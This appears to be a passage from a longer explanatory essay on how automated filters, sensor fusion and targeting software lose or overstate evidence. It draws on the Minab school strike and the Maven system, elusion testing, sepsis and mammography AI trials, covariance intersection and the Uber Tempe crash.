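On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, at about 10:45 a.m. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the dead at 175 or more, including scores of primary-school-age children. Other outlets gave figures above 160 or 170. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US officials told *The New York Times* that an investigation, then still under way, had found the United States responsible.

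The most widely reported cause is outdated intelligence. According to Military Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the target's coordinates using information from the Defense Intelligence Agency that nobody had updated to reflect the school.

The Decoder reported that the US military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. According to a more specific account, attributed to Bloomberg's reporting in June and September, an analyst wrote the note in 2019 in a software tool with no link to the official target database, and the Maven Smart System recommended the site as a target. Maven, built by Palantir, is the Pentagon's main targeting software. It merges data from many sources and helps staff choose targets and weapons. The table marks the date of the note, the missing link and Maven's recommendation as unconfirmed.

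| Handover | What journalists have reported | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The site to anyone who looked | Public information about a school, and satellite images with new walls and a separate entrance | Whether anyone choosing targets looked at either |
| Analyst's note to target database | The military missed the note. Unconfirmed: it dated from 2019 and was in an unlinked tool | Whether the analyst tried to get the target record changed, and who else could read the note |
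| Defense Intelligence Agency to Central Command | Outdated intelligence, with no school in it | How old the record was, and whether its age was visible |
| Target data to Maven | Unconfirmed: Maven recommended the site | Whether planners would have chosen it anyway |
| Coordinates to approval | Little that is firm | Whether a person verified the target |

The handover from the analyst's note to the database is the unusual one. If the unconfirmed account is right, the handover never took place, and the evidence chain that ended in the strike didn't include the note at all. No summary had shortened the note, and no classifier had given it a low score.

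### How much of Minab was AI?

Accounts of AI's part in the strike appear to conflict. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise concluded from the findings at the time that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target, and pointed to outdated data. But at the end of March, Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role. According to the account attributed to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site.

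Much of the contradiction disappears once it is clear which system "AI" refers to. Maven may have played a part in choosing the target even if a chatbot did not, because Maven is a much larger system for merging data and planning strikes. Software can also carry forward an error that people are to blame for, as it would if they left an old record in a database and the software then recommended the site based on that record.

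It is still disputed whether the strike would have happened without the software. There is a fairly strong argument that it would have. Armed forces bombed the wrong buildings because of old records long before Maven, and Semafor's account suggests that people could easily have made this mistake unaided. Reviewers who had only old information and didn't compare new satellite photos with earlier ones would have seen no strong reason to question the target. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

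The opposing argument is about speed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it. That averages one target every 86 seconds, which doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because many teams work at once and staff may have prepared a large share of the targets before the war. With 100 teams and no preparation, each target would get about 2.4 hours of one team's time. At a tenth of the pace, the same teams would have had 24 hours for each. Whether the shorter time was enough depends on how many people checked targets and how much of the checking the software could do, and neither figure is public.

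The military may already have been short of targeting staff. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the project behind Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He also thought that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Both points put the responsibility on people, but they also suggest why fast software would be risky here, since it multiplied the number of targets in a field that was short of people to check them.

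The Pentagon's inquiry could answer several of these questions, but its findings do not appear to be public. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the military was still investigating, and Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether AI had a role. In May, Klare described the investigation as ongoing. The accounts of the strike here rest on unnamed officials, preliminary findings and outside analysis. It is therefore too early to attribute the strike to either human error or AI error, although there is better evidence for the outdated record than for any particular claim about Maven.

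### Checking backward and checking sideways

In the ship case, the chain of reports created a certainty that the evidence didn't support and gave it an official form. Officials caught the error by checking the report against the underlying intelligence. The same check might well have failed in Minab, because the target record agreed with the coordinates. The reasons for doubt were outside that record, in the note, in public information and in newer images.

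To catch that kind of failure, a reviewer has to start from the place instead of the report and find out what else anyone knows about it. A promise that a human will review every target is less of a safeguard than it sounds, because a reviewer who sees only the data the software used can catch errors in the software's reasoning but not in the data.

So much was at stake in Minab that even a doubtful note should have been enough reason to stop and look. Nobody could defend an exact figure for the loss of a school full of children, but suppose that hitting a real military building gains 1 and hitting a school loses 1,000. By the formula from the last section, the threshold for striking is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. If the note had just a 1% chance of being right, the probability of a military target would be 99%, which is below the threshold.

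One objection is that the note stands out only in hindsight. The tool may have held thousands of notes, many of them wrong or trivial, and people who search everything will find some reason to doubt almost any target. How serious this problem is depends on how often a search turns up a conflicting note. If 5% of 1,000 targets had one, and an analyst needed half an hour to resolve each conflict, the work would take 25 hours, or about three people for a day. If 60% had one, it would take 300 hours, and commanders in a hurry would probably start ignoring the conflicts.

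Software could do much of the searching, since computers are good at matching the coordinates in one database to the notes in another. The remedy for Minab may therefore be to automate that step. The ship case suggests a need for more human checking, because the chatbot had already combined several kinds of intelligence and nobody compared the result with the sources before the report went out.

The age of a record would have been useful even without the note. Suppose that 2% of the buildings in a target database change their use each year. After seven years, about 13% of the descriptions are wrong (1 − 0.98⁷), and a planner can't tell which ones from the descriptions alone. A planner who sees "military compound, last checked seven years ago" has a reason to request a new photograph. If the screen shows only "military compound", the planner can't tell whether the description is seven years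 old or from last week.

Leaving out the date makes a screen easier to read, and this sort of pressure worries Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence. *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson's essay, also in the September issue of the CIA's journal, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make it harder for analysts to hold back from a conclusion. The pressure comes from how the systems work rather than from anyone's intentions, and it rarely causes an immediate error. An organisation can therefore use a fast, clear display for years and take the lack of accidents as proof that nobody needed the details it left out.

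## Filtering evidence and turning scores into alerts

If the unconfirmed account of Minab is right, the note about the school stayed out of the chain of reports because nobody had linked two databases. Filters deliberately keep out far more evidence. A program that picks out threat reports or raises hospital alarms is useful only because people don't have to review most of what comes in.

In exchange, the reader loses the score behind each item, which the filter reduces to a yes or no, and the items the filter discards. The reader often doesn't know how many items were discarded, let alone what they were.

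Suppose an intelligence office receives 10,000 reports a week, of which 100 matter. Its filter has a sensitivity of 90%, so it keeps 90% of the reports that matter, and a specificity of 95%, so it discards 95% of the rest.

| | Matter | Don't matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Discarded | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The analyst sees 585 reports, of which about 15% matter. She never learns of the 10 important reports among the 9,415 discards.

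Losing the scores matters when she doesn't have time to read every flagged report. Suppose 85 of the 585 reports scored very high and 60 of those matter, while the other 500 scored just above the cut-off and 30 of those matter. If she has time for only 85 reports and can see the scores, she can read the highest-scoring ones and find 60 that matter. If all 585 are just labeled "flagged" and she picks 85 at random, she will find about 13.

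The label's meaning also depends on what comes in. The share of flagged items that matter, called the precision or positive predictive value, is

precision = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

where b is the share of all incoming items that matter. In a quiet week, when only 20 of the 10,000 reports matter, the same filter flags 517 reports and just 18 of them are important. Precision has fallen from 15% to 3.5%, although nobody has touched the software and the screen looks the same as before.

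### Mistaking the survivors for a fair sample

An analyst who reads only flagged reports may also misjudge the full set of incoming reports and the events they describe. If she treats the 585 flagged reports as a fair sample, she will think that 15% of incoming reports matter, when the true figure is 1%. If an engineer lowers the cut-off, more reports about some country will reach her, and she may conclude that the country has become more dangerous.

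Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested how well people allow for evidence they don't see. Participants in a laboratory in Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, which a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with the guess, and held back some or all of those that didn't. All participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

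In one round, people who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so a careful person would count each as about 70 and estimate the average as 110. The 74 people in this condition answered 119 on average. A control group of 38 people, who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, averaged almost exactly 110.

Many participants accounted for the hidden numbers correctly, but many others simply averaged the numbers on the screen. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't help. A reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut the error by about half, which suggests that people often hadn't thought about them. Enke also found that people forgot the hidden numbers more often when the visible ones were harder to work with, so a busy analyst with 585 reports might do worse than the participants in Bonn. But her experience also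 gives her reasons to wonder what she isn't being sent.

The mistake can reinforce itself if people use filtered evidence to decide where to look next. *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025) models a police officer who treats a shift without a patrol as a shift without crime. Suppose officers patrol a neighbourhood for 5 shifts out of 20 and catch a crime in 2 of them. The rate is 2 in 5, but someone who treats the other 15 shifts as crime-free will calculate 2 in 20, send fewer patrols, and catch even fewer crimes. In the model, this person also becomes more confident, because they count every unpatrolled shift as data.

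A filter can have the same problem if its engineers retrain it only on items that people have reviewed. Nobody reviews the items it discards, so the training data never shows which ones it discarded wrongly.

### Auditing the discard pile

In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and software often sorts millions of files to find them. Lawyers have a standard way to check what the software discards, called the elusion test. A person reads a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed. According to *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, the test is popular partly because relevant documents can be so rare that a random sample of the whole collection would have to be enormous.

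Courts can require an elusion test, which checks a sample of discarded documents for relevant ones that were missed. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case about a fan worn around the neck, in which an agreed order required the plaintiff to redo part of its document search and run an elusion test. The test covered documents that people had read and rejected as well as those the search terms had missed, so it could catch human mistakes too.

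Suppose the intelligence office randomly samples 300 of its 9,415 discarded reports and finds nothing important. If 1% of the discards were important, a sample of that size would still contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). By the usual 95% standard, the office can rule out a share of important discards much above 1%, but 1% is about 94 reports. The filter caught 90 important reports, so it could still be missing about half of all the important ones.

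| Discards read, none important | Highest miss rate not ruled out | Reports missed at that rate | Sensitivity at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 94 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 28 | 76% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 91% |

The general formula for the highest rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, where n is the number of discards read.

In the example, the pile contains 10 important reports, and a sample of 300 has about a 72% chance of containing none of them. An office that reports only "no misses found" would be overstating what this weak test shows. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* similarly warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate how much a search has found. It recommends also sampling the documents that people have accepted and rejected in review. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a guide to a document-review program, describes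 one test that samples the discard pile and another that samples the whole project.

The office can find more misses with the same 300 readings by using the scores to choose which discards to read. If 8 of the 10 misses are among the 500 discards just below the cut-off, reading 300 of those 500 would turn up about five of them. The office should still read some of the lowest-scoring discards, because a search near the cut-off won't find a report that the filter mistakenly scored near zero.

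All of this assumes that the person reviewing a discarded item can tell whether the filter was wrong to discard it. A lawyer can usually tell whether a document is relevant, but an analyst may not know that a dull report about fertiliser sales mattered until after a bombing. Filters are easier to test in medicine, because records usually show whether the patients they passed over later fell ill.

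### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals use software that monitors patients for sepsis. Epic, an electronic health records company, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. With alerts set for scores of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving it a sensitivity of 33%. It also added little to what doctors already knew, because only 183 of the sepsis patients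 it identified had not received antibiotics in time.

The chance of sepsis was 6.6% across all stays and 5.4% among the 31,484 stays without an alert. A doctor therefore learned little about a patient's risk from the absence of an alert.

Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

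These results are for the first version of Epic's model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. By August 2025, according to the company, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The researchers measured how well the model ranked patients using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the old version's at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's cut-off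 at the score that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

Two other teams ran the second version without showing doctors the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, which had trained the model on its own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, which used the standard model without training it on local patients.

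| Health system | Version | Cut-off | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 6 | 33% | 12% |
| Michigan, 2024–25 | 2 | 14 | 60% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 2 | 29 | 60% | 26% |
| Emory | 2 | 37 | 60% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2 | 35 | 60% | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | 2 | 9 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts | 2, untrained | 25 | 62% | 14.5% |

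The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the studies defined sepsis and selected patients in somewhat different ways. But the cut-offs for version 2 differ far too much for one hospital to use another's. With the cut-offs in the table, a patient who scores 30 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Dutta and colleagues also point out that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. A doctor who changes jobs would have to relearn what the alert means, but would probably assume it meant the same thing.

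"No alert" can also mean that the model had no usable score, though a doctor could easily take it to mean that the score was low. The new model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients, who had no usable score, made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

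Even the overall AUC can overstate how well a filter works. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.89 across all encounters, but 68% of those were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and most such patients are easy to distinguish from someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom sepsis is harder to distinguish, the AUC was 0.75.

Because the score updates every 15 minutes, one patient can set off repeated alerts, so many hospitals add a second filter that mutes further alerts for some hours. Wong and colleagues recommend this, having found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts. But Tuttle and colleagues found that muting lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53 when they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Without muting, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. They think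 the AUC fell because early false alarms muted later alerts that would have come just before the patient became septic.

The Tufts figures are probably worse than many hospitals would see, since the other two teams judged individual predictions too and got AUCs of 0.75 or more over a few hours. But the problem with muting could arise with any version, because a doctor who dismisses one alert hasn't said she wants no more for the next eight hours.

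Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would count as a correct discard. The study also didn't measure whether the alerts helped anyone survive.

### MASAI, a filter judged by what it missed

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers tested an AI filter by following up the people it did not flag. In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. For half of the 105,934 women in the trial, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

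Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists found 338 cancers with the AI and 262 without it. Readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248, and the false-positive rate hardly changed.

Those results didn't settle what the filter had missed. For that, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Women with a normal result are the discard pile of a screening programme, and a two-year follow-up checks the whole pile instead of a sample. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, gave the outcome:

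| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, or 12% fewer. The trial's 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance, and the trial doesn't support AusDoc's headline, which credits the AI with cutting interval cancers by 12%. The researchers had set out to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse, and they did, though the interval's upper end of 18% is close to that limit.

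The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, or 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%. Roughly two thirds of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if 11 of the 76 would otherwise have become interval cancers, that leaves 65, some of which might have been found at the next screening, when they would have been larger, and some of which might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up can't distinguish between these possibilities.

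An interval cancer doesn't necessarily mean that someone misread the earlier mammogram. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 69% of cases, the radiologists saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight. Cancers like these don't bias the comparison in MASAI, because random assignment should have put about the same number in both groups.

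MASAI is good evidence for this way of using AI, but not for letting software exclude mammograms unread, because at least one radiologist read every image, including those with the lowest scores. The trial also tested the triage and the marked spots together, so the marks may have helped radiologists find enough cancers to offset those missed without a second reader.

### Choosing how to filter

The first decision is usually where to put the cut-off. Suppose the intelligence office lowers its cut-off, which raises sensitivity to 95% and reduces specificity to 90%. The analyst now gets 1,085 reports instead of 585 and can find five additional important ones, or one for every 100 extra reports. The extra reading is worthwhile if the important report might prevent a bombing.

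But a longer list can make her less careful. If she recognises 98% of the important reports when she has 585 to read, she finds about 88. If she is tired and recognises only 90% when she has 1,085 to read, she finds about 86, so the more sensitive filter leads her to find fewer. So the office should test the filter together with the analyst and choose the cut-off by how many important reports she finds.

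A middle band of scores avoids some of this trade-off. The office could send the 85 reports with very high scores straight to the analyst and have a colleague check the 500 borderline ones more quickly. MASAI did something similar by varying the number of readers, and Wong and colleagues suggest nurse checks at the bedside to sort true sepsis alerts from false ones. But if no one has time to read the reports in the middle band, they are in effect discarded.

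Showing people the near misses takes less work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another breast screening study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading. An office could do the reverse and have a person check the twenty highest-scoring items the AI discarded each day. In the lung scan example, that would probably have caught the patient whose report scored 0.47.

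The screen can at least include a note about the evidence that was filtered out. A simple reminder halved the error in Enke's experiment, so a line such as "585 shown, 9,415 not shown; about 1 in 1,000 of those not shown mattered at the last audit" might help. It takes up very little room, though nobody seems to have tested that wording on analysts.

The figure in that line has to come from regular sampling. If the office reads 300 random discards every week, after ten weeks it will have read 3,000 and probably found about three misses, which is enough for a rough estimate. Adding up the weeks makes sense only while the filter and its material stay the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites, the live data differed enough from the earlier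 data that they had to reset the cut-off. The office should restart its count whenever someone updates the software, moves the cut-off or adds a new source of reports.

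## Combining sensors and sources without counting evidence twice

After filtering, several pieces of evidence often describe the same thing, such as two radar readings of one ship or a hundred reports about one factory. Software can merge them into an estimate that is better than any of them alone, but how much better depends on whether their errors are independent. If the software treats evidence that shares an origin or an error as independent, which is called double counting, the merged estimate looks more certain than it should.

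### Weighting each sensor by its precision

Suppose two coastal radars measure how far offshore a ship is. Each gives an estimate and a variance, which is the average squared size of its error. The standard method gives each estimate a weight of 1 divided by its variance, so that the more precise radar counts for more:

x = (x₁/v₁ + x₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

v = 1 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the estimates, v₁ and v₂ are their variances, and x and v are the merged estimate and its variance. If one radar gives 20 km with a variance of 1 and the other gives 25 km with a variance of 4, the merged estimate is 21 km with a variance of 0.8. This is the smallest variance of any weighted average if the errors are independent and average zero, and the stated variances are right.

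The merged variance v doesn't show when one of these conditions fails, because it depends only on the stated variances and not on the readings. Two radars with a variance of 4 each produce a merged variance of 2 if they put the ship at 20 km and 21 km. They also produce 2 if they put it at 20 km and 60 km, and the software then places the ship at 40 km, where neither radar detected anything. An officer who gets only the merged estimate can't tell that the radars disagreed.

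### What happens when the errors are shared

Now suppose that both radars use the same faulty correction for the weather, so they always make the same error. Averaging two identical errors doesn't make them smaller, so the variance of the average is still 4, but the formula gives 2. The software reports a 95% interval of about ±2.8 km, which contains the ship only 83% of the time.

More copies make it worse:

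| Radars sharing one error | Stated variance | Stated 95% interval | How often it contains the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | ±3.9 km | 95% |
| 2 | 2 | ±2.8 km | 83% |
| 4 | 1 | ±2.0 km | 67% |
| 10 | 0.4 | ±1.2 km | 46% |
| 100 | 0.04 | ±0.4 km | 16% |

Real sensors usually share only part of their error. If the correlation between any two radars' errors is ρ, the average of n radars with a variance of 4 each has a true variance of 4(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ at 0.5, averaging two radars gives a variance of 3, instead of the 2 that independent errors would give, and even a thousand radars can't bring it below 2.

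This can change what the officer does. Suppose she may board the ship only if she is at least 96% sure that it is inside a closed zone. The merged estimate puts the ship 3 km inside the boundary. With a variance of 2, the probability that it is inside is 98%, so she boards. With the true variance of 4, the probability is 93%, and she should wait.

The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose two classifiers each give an 80% chance that a photo shows a smuggling ship, and that smuggling and innocent ships were equally likely beforehand. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. If the classifiers' errors are independent, their odds multiply to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if both used the same image and always make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing and the combined probability is still 80%.

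Software can also count the background rate twice, which may make it too doubtful about a rare event rather than too sure. If only 10% of ships smuggle, each classifier's 80% already takes that low rate into account. Multiplying the two classifiers' odds counts the rate twice and gives 94%, but the correct figure for two independent classifiers is 99.3%.

### Evidence that comes back around

When many programs use one another's output, they can easily end up sharing errors. In the Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) recommend thinking of a robot's software as a graph, with information flowing between parts that run at different speeds. A drone might detect objects about 30 times a second and update its 3D map twice a second, while its route planner uses the latest output of each. If the detector and the map depend on the same camera,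 a smear on its lens affects both.

A station can even receive its own evidence back and count it twice. Suppose stations A and B have independent estimates with a variance of 4 each. A sends its estimate to B, which merges the two and correctly calculates a variance of 2. B then sends the result back to A, which merges it with its original reading as if the two were independent. A now calculates a variance of 1.33, but its own reading makes up two thirds of the new estimate, and the true variance has risen from 2 to 2.22.

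An analyst can look for a shared error by checking whether two sensors agree too well. If two radars have independent errors with a variance of 4 each, the squared difference between their readings should average 8. If the errors have correlation ρ, it should average 8(1 − ρ), so an average of 2 implies a correlation of about 0.75. This check doesn't require the ship's true position, but the stated variances have to be right. It will also miss a constant offset that both radars share and their stated variances leave out.

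Engineers need readings taken at the same moments to do this. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, shows that knowing each sensor's typical error pattern is not enough. Two sensors may both be least accurate in the same direction and still have independent errors, while two that are least accurate in perpendicular directions may have strongly correlated errors. Checking one component of the error at a time can also understate the correlation. In one of Graf's examples, each component of one source's error has a correlation of only 0.4 with each component of the other's, but the sums of the components have a correlation of 0.8. If the components are errors to the east and north, 0.8 is the correlation along the northeast diagonal.

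### Covariance intersection

Often nobody knows how strongly the errors are linked. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced a cautious method for this situation in 1997, called covariance intersection. It uses covariance matrices, which extend variance to several quantities at once. For a position on a map, the matrix P contains the variance in each direction and how the errors in the two directions move together. If A and B are the two estimates, then

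P⁻¹ = ωP_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹

x = P(ωP_A⁻¹x_A + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹x_B)

where ω is a number between 0 and 1. The software usually chooses the ω that makes P smallest, for example by minimising the sum of the variances. The ordinary formula adds the two sources' information in full, but here the weights add up to 1, so the same information can't count twice.

With two radars that each have a variance of 4, the combined variance is 4 for any ω. For stations A and B, covariance intersection would correctly keep B's merged estimate, with its variance of 2, and discard A's old reading.

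When there is only one quantity to estimate, the method never does better than the more precise source. It becomes more useful when the sources have different strengths. Suppose sensor A has a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and sensor B has the reverse:

| | East–west variance | North–south variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor A alone | 1 | 9 |
| Sensor B alone | 9 | 1 |
| Merged as independent | 0.9 | 0.9 |
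| Covariance intersection | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Covariance intersection gives a far better overall position than either sensor alone, but its stated variance is twice what independent sensors would justify. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method guarantees the merged estimate isn't overconfident for any ω, but treats all the data as totally correlated and so can't use any independent information. This caution can also lead to bad decisions, because an officer who gets a needlessly wide interval may send a drone she doesn't need or let a smuggler go.

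Engineers can be less cautious if they know which part of the error the sensors might share. Split covariance intersection applies the cautious rule only to that part. If each radar's variance of 4 consists of 2 from a weather correction the radars might share and 2 from its own electronics, the combined estimate has a variance of 3, which is the true variance if the weather errors are identical. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) defines the guarantee behind such methods: the stated uncertainty must be at least as large as the true uncertainty for every correlation consistent with the known facts.

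### Checking the stated variance against the truth

The normalised estimation error squared, or NEES, is a test of whether a merged estimate deserves its stated variance. For one quantity, it is

NEES = (estimate − truth)² / stated variance

For several quantities, the NEES is (x − x̂)ᵀP⁻¹(x − x̂), where x is the truth, x̂ is the estimate and P is the stated covariance. If the stated uncertainty is right, the NEES averages 1 for one quantity, 2 for two, and so on. A higher average means overconfidence. For the two radars with the same error, it averages 4/2 = 2 instead of 1.

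Engineers need enough trials to see this. With 100 independent trials and normally distributed errors, the average for one quantity should fall between about 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of tests if its uncertainty is correctly stated, so an average of 2 is a clear failure. With only five trials, the range is 0.17 to 2.57, so the overconfident radars would usually pass. A hundred readings from one voyage don't count as 100 independent trials, since a radar that is wrong at noon is probably wrong in much the same way a second later.

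The test also requires knowing a ship's true position, so someone has to sail a ship with an accurate satellite receiver past the radars. Finding out the truth is easy enough for radars but much harder for intelligence about a foreign weapons program, where it may come out years later or never.

### Learned detectors and the Air Force test

Neural networks that find objects in images usually give a score instead of a variance. The scores are often overconfident, so engineers calibrate them on test images. But two well-calibrated detectors can still produce an overconfident merged score if they make the same mistakes.

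Engineers can fix this directly by calibrating the merged score too. Suppose they collect 1,000 test images for which both detectors gave an 80% chance of a truck, and 850 of the images show one. The right merged score is then 85%, which lies between the 80% that would be right if the detectors were exact copies and the 94% that would be right if they were independent. The engineers can extend this to other pairs of scores by adding the logarithms of the detectors' odds and multiplying the sum by a fitted number. That number is 1 for independent detectors, 0.5 for copies, and about 0.63 in this example.

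This correction depends on the test images being similar to those the system will process in use. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* described what can happen when they aren't. The US Air Force first ran an experimental target-recognition program with a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant and searched for just one surface-to-surface missile. Testers then switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90%. He blamed the training data.

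The figures are rough because they come from one official's remarks, and the official did not give the number of images or define a correct answer. Still, the gap is so large that these details hardly matter. Driverless-car researchers can photograph more pedestrians from more angles, but Defense One notes that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to get.

Fusion can't correct an error like this. Suppose a detector like the Air Force's gives a 90% chance that a truck carries a missile, when only 25% of trucks with that score carry one. A second, independent detector is well calibrated and gives 30%. If the truck was equally likely to carry a missile or not beforehand, the merged result is 79%, because the first score is further from 50% and so has more influence. If the first detector had reported 25%, the result would have been 12.5%.

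Covariance intersection doesn't help when a sensor understates its variance, and can make the result worse. Suppose one sensor has a stated variance of 1 but a true variance of 25, and another has a correctly stated variance of 4. The ordinary formula gives a merged variance of 0.8, but the true figure is about 16, four times the variance of the second sensor alone. Covariance intersection picks the sensor with the smaller stated variance, so its result has a true variance of 25. The method protects against unknown correlation but assumes each source's stated variance is correct. A NEES test would catch the bad sensor, but only if someone ran it from the new angle.

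### Tempe: a label that kept changing

Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, lost uncertainty in a different way. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. It was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a record of how the software classified her:

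| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
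| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software merged data from lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras. Each time it changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions and predicted its path from scratch. The sensors had followed a person moving steadily across the road for several seconds, but the software kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or traveling along a lane. It never labeled her a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

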